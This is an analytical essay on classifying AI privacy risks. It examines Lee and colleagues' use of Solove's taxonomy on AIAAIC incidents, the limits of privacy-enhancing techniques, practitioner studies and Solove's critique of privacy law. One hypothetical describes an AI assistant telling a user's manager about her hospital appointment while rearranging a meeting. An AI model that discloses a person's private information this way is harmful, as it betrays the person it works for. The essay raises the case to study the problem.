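The case of a Californian artist with a rare medical condition shows the second part of the pattern. In 2022 she found what she believed were photographs from her private medical record in a dataset from LAION, a German non-profit that releases data for machine learning. Developers had used LAION's data to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion. She suspected that someone had stolen a photograph from her late doctor's files and put it online, where LAION's collection process picked it up. If so, the theft had nothing to do with AI. But AI created a reason to gather images on an enormous scale without asking the people in them, so the coders classed the case as exacerbated exclusion.

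Clearview AI's face recognition system both exacerbated and created privacy risks. The company copied about three billion photographs from Facebook, YouTube and other sites to build the system for American police, some of whom used it to identify Black Lives Matter protesters. Collecting the photographs without consent exacerbated exclusion. According to the company, the system could also identify strangers who were only partly visible or wearing a hat, which the study's coders counted as an identification risk created by AI. After the study, the company faced a criminal complaint in Austria over alleged breaches of European data protection law, according to the OECD incident monitor's entry *Clearview AI Faces Criminal Complaint in Europe for Illegal Facial Recognition Practices* (2025).

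Intrusion is an exception to this pattern. The coders judged that AI had exacerbated it in 154 incidents, mainly through capabilities such as recognizing people and detecting what they are doing. The coders also made fine distinctions when judging insecurity. Lee Luda, a Korean chatbot whose developers had trained it on real text conversations, revealed the names, nicknames and home addresses of people in its training data. The coders decided that AI had exacerbated this risk, since an ordinary database does not leak its contents in conversation. When hackers broke into Verkada, a company that sells security cameras with face recognition, the coders judged the risk unchanged because poor security was to blame, although AI made the stolen access more useful.

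The line between "created" and "exacerbated" is less stable than it appears in the table. Lee and colleagues define "exacerbated" using the example of identifying people from low-quality images. In their results, however, they list the same ability among the ways AI creates identification risks, and they count all 124 identification labels as created. They accept that people could already identify faces in camera footage and combine records by hand. They still treat greater scale as creating risks in identification and aggregation, but as exacerbating them in surveillance. If identification and aggregation were moved to "exacerbated", the created labels would fall from 251 to 78, or from 31% of the total to about 10%.

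### The 92.8% figure

The paper's main result is that AI created or exacerbated privacy risks in 298 of the 321 incidents, or 92.8%. Changing a label from "created" to "exacerbated", or the reverse, would not affect this figure, because it combines the two. The figure is high partly because an incident counts if AI changed any of its risks, even if the others would have been the same without AI.

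Counting by label gives a more modest result. For 133 of the 820 labels, or 16%, AI did not change the risk, and more than half of those labels were for exclusion. In one such case, a short-term rental company secretly used public social media posts to decide whether customers were trustworthy. The coders reasoned that the secrecy would have been just as bad without AI. But if they also labelled the scoring as an aggregation risk created by AI, the incident would still count towards the 298.

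The selection of cases probably raised the figure as well. The coders dropped 21 cases for not involving AI, including data leaks unrelated to its use or development. This was reasonable for a study of AI products, but in some of those cases a company may have used AI without it making a difference. Counting all 21 as cases where AI changed nothing would lower the figure to 87%, which is still high. The result is good evidence that AI usually altered some part of the privacy problem in these incidents. It is much weaker evidence of how often AI makes a difference in the products people use, since most of those never appear in an incident database.

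### What the database leaves out

The counts also depend on the tags. If the untagged cases that the coders did not read resemble the 69 they read, about a hundred more involve privacy, though the sample is small and the number could plausibly be anywhere from 55 to 160. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), a study of AIAAIC by researchers at the University of Waterloo, had the same problem. It used the twelve categories to define a privacy incident, together with a list of ethical principles. The researchers checked 20 reports without a privacy or ethics tag and found that 12 fitted their definitions. Those definitions were broader, so the two rates are not comparable, but a missing tag is clearly poor evidence that a case does not involve privacy.

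A larger problem is that incidents reach AIAAIC mostly after someone has made them public. AIAAIC says on its submission form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, that it is particularly interested in demonstrable harm and in cases where secrecy contributed to a backlash. It also defines an incident as a "sudden" event, so harms that build up gradually are unlikely to appear, as Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*. This matters for Solove's taxonomy because he compared privacy problems to pollution. Unlike a deepfake, which has an obvious victim and a date, a company's quiet reuse of customer data over many years may never produce an event to report. The Waterloo researchers found that AI developers and the organizations using their systems each disclosed fewer than 5% of the incidents, so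 the database is likely to miss much of what happens inside companies.

AIAAIC also has a language bias. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of AI incidents involving children, used AIAAIC and two similar databases and cautioned that all three rely mainly on English-language news, legal and regulatory reports. Even if a database captured every news report, its counts would not measure how often AI use causes each harm. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a raw count depends on how readily people report a harm, how widely they use the technology, and how often each use causes harm. The 150 surveillance incidents and 17 exposure incidents therefore do not show that surveillance is nine times as common as exposure, let alone nine times as serious.

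Lee and colleagues do not present their dataset as representative. They chose documented incidents because there was already plenty of speculation about AI and they wanted risks that had actually occurred. They also tested AIAAIC's coverage. Of 15 AI privacy incidents that they collected from social media, research papers and other sources, AIAAIC contained 13 and the AI Incident Database contained five. They then checked a random 50 of the 151 entries in the AI Incident Database that mentioned privacy. Twenty were irrelevant, 17 were already in AIAAIC, and 13 were missing from it but resembled cases that the taxonomy covered. The 11 untagged cases had not revealed a new type of risk either.

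These checks support the claim that the twelve categories cover the main kinds of publicly reported incident. They cannot reveal unreported harms, because all the comparison cases were public too. The untagged sample is also too small to rule out rarer types. If one in twenty of the untagged privacy cases involved a kind of risk missing from the list, a random sample of 11 would include none of those cases more than half the time.

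## What later AI work has done with the categories

Developers who want to protect privacy in AI systems often use techniques that protect training data. Lee and colleagues compared the best-known techniques with their twelve categories and concluded that these techniques address only some of the risks of processing data.

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can affect the result of a computation. Suppose that D and D′ are two datasets that differ only in one person's records. A training procedure M is differentially private, with parameter ε, if for every set S of possible results

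Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

When ε is 0.1, adding one person's records makes any result at most about 11% more likely. Developers usually achieve this by adding random noise during training, which reduces the model's accuracy. Anyone who studies the finished model can then learn very little about whether a particular patient's file was in the training data.

Federated learning trains a model without gathering the data in one place. Each phone or hospital trains a copy on its own records and sends the resulting changes to a central server, which combines them. Auditing tools such as Privacy Meter attack a finished model to see what it leaks, for example by trying to tell whether a given record was in the training data. An audit can reveal a leak but can't prevent it, and it happens after the developers have collected the data.

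Lee and colleagues describe a classifier that is supposed to predict whether someone is a criminal from a photograph of their face. A developer could build it with federated learning, so that the training photographs never left the machines that held them. The classifier would still be used to judge people's character from their faces, which is the physiognomy risk. The people in the photographs might still not have agreed to have them collected (exclusion), and the developer could still share the classifier's predictions without consent (disclosure).

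*What's Privacy Good for?* (2025) gives a similar example for differential privacy, which protects the people whose data trained the model. A hiring system trained with differential privacy can still learn secrets about job candidates, who may not be in the training data.

The table extends the comparison to all twelve categories. Lee and colleagues discuss only a few of them in this context, so most entries are inferences from their definitions and incidents.

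| Category | What the techniques can do | What they leave |
|---|---|---|
| Insecurity | Reduce what a model reveals about its training data | Stolen passwords and badly protected servers |
| Disclosure | Let organizations train a model together without exchanging records | Models that infer facts and pass them on |
| Identification | Make it harder to trace a model's output to someone in the training data | Face recognition used on passers-by |
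| Surveillance | Keep recordings on the device | The recording itself |
| Increased accessibility | Replace a public dataset with noisy statistics | Datasets already in circulation |
| Secondary use, exclusion | Very little | Training for a new purpose without notice or consent |
| Aggregation, physiognomy | Protect people in the training data | Predictions about everyone else |
| Exposure, distortion | Make a model less likely to reproduce a training photograph | Deepfakes made from a picture that the user supplies |
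| Intrusion | Very little | Cameras and workplace monitoring |

These techniques help most when a developer would otherwise collect everyone's records. The UK's National Health Service, for instance, shared 1.6 million patients' records, including HIV diagnoses, with Google to develop a model that detects acute kidney injury. Federated training might have let the hospitals keep those records. Lee and colleagues object to calling a product "privacy-preserving" solely because it uses such methods, though they do not advise against using them. They note that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed Google's plan to replace tracking cookies with a form of federated learning.

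Developers are more hopeful about the techniques. For *We are not Future-ready*, Klymenko, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 AI developers in Europe in the summer of 2024. Several regarded differential privacy as the "gold standard", and one thought that developers could mitigate all the technological risks with a bit of effort. But they reported very little use of any technique beyond a few such as anonymization. Asked to rank five kinds of risk by urgency, they put misuse through harmful applications, such as deepfakes, first with an average rank of 2.72, just ahead of poor data management at 2.76. None of the three techniques would stop that misuse. The ranking is weak evidence of priorities, however, because the developers disagreed widely and many were thinking of misinformation in general when they discussed misuse.

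### From the categories to product teams

Lee, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know If We're Doing Good*, interviewed 35 practitioners from 25 companies who had all taken part in privacy work on consumer AI products. The researchers asked them what privacy meant for a particular product and matched the answers to Solove's types. Fourteen people raised insecurity, ten identification, four exclusion, three surveillance and two secondary use. No answers matched aggregation, or any type of dissemination or invasion.

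This is almost the reverse of the CHI study, in which intrusion was the largest category and insecurity was joint smallest. The contrast suggests that many practitioners think of privacy mainly as preventing data leaks. The interviewers deliberately gave no examples of AI risks, so participants who never mentioned deepfakes may still have known about them. But they recruited only people with experience of privacy work, and other developers probably know less.

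Ignorance was only part of the problem. Nineteen of the 35 said they did privacy work to comply with laws or policies, and six said compliance also held them back, since it was hard to raise further concerns about a product that already met the rules. Nine put functionality and user experience first. One engineer said the company rewarded people for delivering on time, which made privacy an afterthought, and a better list of risks would do little to change such incentives.

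In their 2023 article in *Communications of the ACM*, Sauvik Das, Hao-Ping Lee and Jodi Forlizzi recommended mapping AI's capabilities to the privacy threats they pose and using a design method that weighs a product's usefulness against its intrusiveness. They described an earlier study of a Facebook feature that would let people share a post only with a group such as "friends who like pizza". Participants liked the idea at first, but most thought it was not worth the loss of privacy once they saw what data processing it would involve.

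*Privy* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) turns the twelve categories into a tool for people who are not privacy experts. A user describes a planned product, lists its intended and unintended uses, and works out what the AI must be able to do and what data it needs. The user then picks the most relevant and severe of the twelve risks, with definitions and real incidents to consult, and drafts a plan to reduce them. After trying an early version with 11 practitioners, the researchers built two final versions, a worksheet and one in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 suggests uses, risks and questions to consider.

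They randomly assigned 24 other practitioners to one version or the other. Each assessed either a meeting assistant or an audience selector much like the Facebook feature, and chose three risks. Thirteen privacy experts then rated the reports on a six-point scale without knowing which version had produced them. They rated the relevance of the risks at 5.09 on average for the GPT-4.1 version and 4.06 for the worksheet. Their ratings of whether the plans dealt with the risks were lower, averaging 4.37 and 3.35 respectively, where 3 means "slightly disagree" and 4 "slightly agree". The practitioners were more confident in their plans, which they rated as effective for 56 of the 72 risks.

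The experiment shows that GPT-4.1 improved the reports, but it can't show whether the categories did, because both groups used them. Some of the improvement may also be text that GPT-4.1 wrote, since the tool offered an example of every risk and participants could accept it unchanged. Participants' comments are better evidence for the categories. One who had used the worksheet said that a lot came up that they had not considered. Another needed the model's examples to tell disclosure from exposure, two categories that Bartow had thought overlapped.

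Participants also described obstacles that this kind of tool can't remove. One said that leadership would decide whether to act on a risk. Another said that developers would not let such a report reach their managers because they would fear getting into trouble over what they had missed.

In *Shaping the future*, published by the International Association of Privacy Professionals, the Brazilian lawyers Moraes and Previtali call the twelve categories "a great starting point" for companies' risk assessments. They explain how AI affects each category but leave out how often the coders judged that AI had changed nothing. Their endorsement doesn't show that companies use the categories, which have also not become a standard among researchers. Klymenko and colleagues, who drew their five kinds of risk from 13 technical surveys, described the field as having "no unifying taxonomy".

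### Chatbots, agents and the four empty categories

Lee and colleagues suggested how AI could lead to incidents in the four categories that had none in August 2023: blackmail, interrogation, breach of confidentiality and decisional interference.

Blackmail is the clearest case, since a blackmailer can use a convincing fake instead of a real secret. In June 2023 the FBI warned that people were already turning victims' ordinary photographs into explicit images and using them for harassment and extortion. AI was therefore already affecting blackmail, and the category was empty because of what the database contained. Fakes don't fit Solove's definition neatly, since it covers threats to disclose personal information, and a person who threatens to publish a fabricated picture is threatening distortion or exposure.

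Lee and colleagues' example of interrogation is a hypothetical chatbot that imitates a person to extract information. This only partly fits Solove's category, which involves some pressure to answer, because people may tell a friendly chatbot a great deal without feeling pressured. If the company behind the chatbot promised to keep the conversation private and then shared it, that would be a breach of confidentiality in Solove's sense, though perhaps not in the study's narrower sense.

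Their examples of decisional interference include personalized propaganda and recommendation systems that steer people towards what advertisers want. These resemble the manipulation that Angel and Calo could not find on Solove's list. Classifying them as decisional interference would fill that gap, but it would also stretch the category to cover much of advertising.

Newer systems also raise problems in the categories that already had incidents. *Position* (2025), which argues that privacy in language models involves more than memorized training data, sorts incidents partly by the role the model plays. A model that repeats someone's details from its training data acts as a data store, and the natural label is insecurity or disclosure. An agent that leaks a database after an attacker compromises its document search is also an insecurity problem. When someone uses a "deep research" tool to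 collect scattered public facts about a stranger, the problems are aggregation and increased accessibility. The Supreme Court had much the same concern in *Reporters Committee*, but the searcher no longer needs a file that the FBI has already compiled.

The paper's example of inference, in which a model works out a precise location from a seemingly anonymous photograph, is harder to classify. It is neither aggregation nor physiognomy. It counts as identification if the location reveals who took the picture, but otherwise neither list has an obvious label for it.

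AI agents carry out tasks for a user and often need access to several parts of that person's life. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that they may move information between settings that users would ordinarily keep separate, and may share it with other agents. Suppose an assistant reads a woman's private email and, while rearranging a work meeting, tells her manager about a hospital appointment. This could count as disclosure, and perhaps secondary use, in Solove's taxonomy. But she gave the assistant access to her email and asked it to rearrange the meeting, so these categories don't settle whether it should have mentioned the appointment.

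### Sorting by component or by context

Engineers often find it more useful to know which part of a system to fix than which of Solove's categories a risk belongs to. Billiris and colleagues (2025) took 19 risks from 45 studies and sorted them by where they arise in an AI system. Klymenko and colleagues' five kinds of risk also roughly follow the stages of building and using a model. Klymenko and colleagues distinguish between a model accidentally repeating its training data and an attacker deliberately reconstructing those data. Solove's list would put both under insecurity, although they may call for different defences.

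Classifying risks by component works less well when every component functions as intended. The criminality classifier could have secure servers, lawfully obtained photographs and no leaks, and still be harmful because of how its owner uses it. Klymenko and colleagues' category for harmful applications groups pornographic deepfakes with political propaganda. Solove's types distinguish the humiliation of exposure from the false impression created by distortion, and a victim may need different remedies for each.

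Contextual integrity, a theory developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, deals better with the hospital appointment because it gives a reason, which Solove's list does not, for calling one disclosure improper and another acceptable. It holds that a flow of information respects privacy if it fits the norms of its setting. Whether it fits depends on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and the terms on which it is shared. The clinic may send the woman her appointment, and she may choose to tell her manager, but an assistant that tells the manager unasked breaks the norms of medical confidentiality.

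It is also useful for testing language models, because a researcher can write a scenario that specifies the people and the information, then check whether the model's action fits the norm. *PrivacyLens*, which *Say Something Else* (2026) cites in its work on contextual privacy, uses this method to test language models' awareness of privacy norms as they act. "Aggregation" and "exclusion" are harder to turn into tests with right answers, because each label identifies a kind of problem but not when it is serious enough to avoid.

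Contextual integrity requires an information flow and a norm to judge it by. Solove's list includes insecurity before a leak and intrusion that reveals nothing, though neither involves a flow. Norms may also be missing or disputed for new practices, such as training a model on old forum posts. With a list of problems, an assessor at least knows to ask about secondary use and exclusion before a norm has settled.

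### Solove's own account of AI

Solove considers AI's privacy problems less new than the CHI study suggests. In *Artificial Intelligence and Privacy* (2025), he argues that they are often variations of old ones, which AI "remixes" and frequently makes much worse. In the article's 2024 draft, he refers readers to his 2006 taxonomy for the old problems and warns against "AI exceptionalism", by which he means treating AI as so special that people overlook its continuity with the past. He fears that legislators will add an AI law on top of privacy laws that already work badly, which he compares to adding a storey to a building with unstable foundations.

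Solove could accept nearly all of Lee and colleagues' judgments about which privacy risks AI creates, because most of those risks fall under his existing types. Only physiognomy adds a type to his list.

Solove organizes the article by an AI system's inputs and outputs. The main problem with inputs is scraping, the automated copying of data from websites. In *The Great Scrape* (2024), Solove and Woodrow Hartzog, another privacy scholar, argue that scraping violates nearly all the main principles of privacy law, including consent and limits on secondary use. Scrapers have largely escaped the law by acting as if anyone may take whatever is public. The argument relies on several of Solove's types. People who posted photographs for friends did not agree to train a face recognition system (secondary use), and they usually do not know this has happened (exclusion). Someone may also have combined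 the photographs with other facts about them (aggregation).

The outputs include inferences, which Solove thinks privacy law handles especially badly. Many laws limit data collection most strictly, but a company that infers a fact creates new data without collecting it from anyone. In his October 2026 essay *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law*, he returns to Target's pregnancy predictions to show the effect on consent. Shoppers thought they were telling Target that they had bought soap and lotion. Even if they had read and agreed to a privacy notice, they could not have agreed to reveal what they did not know their purchases would reveal.

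Solove also criticizes the special protection that many laws give to sensitive data, such as information about health or religion, and sees no easy way to decide which data it should cover. If a law protects only data that are obviously sensitive, a company can infer the same facts from ordinary purchases. If it also protects any data from which someone could infer those facts, nearly all personal data become sensitive and the special rules serve no purpose.

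He supports the argument with a review of 327 studies of inference and with several results based on Facebook likes, from which researchers correctly identified people's race 95% of the time, their political party 85% of the time and their drug use 65% of the time. The last figure is much less impressive than the first, since a coin toss between two equally common answers would be right half the time. Weak predictions are still a problem for the law, because a company may act on a wrong guess about someone's drug use, and if it passes the guess on, the person also suffers distortion.

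Solove relies mainly on aggregation for this argument, along with secondary use and exclusion. He does not add a category for inference, although cases like the anonymous photograph suggest that the taxonomy needs one. His attack on consent also affects the taxonomy, because secondary use depends on the absence of consent. A company could avoid the label by getting people to click "agree" to a notice that, on Solove's own account, hardly anyone reads or understands. He wants the law to rely less on such choices and more on duties that companies can't meet by asking for permission. A definition of secondary use that fitted this view would need criteria for which new uses are wrong even when people have agreed to them.
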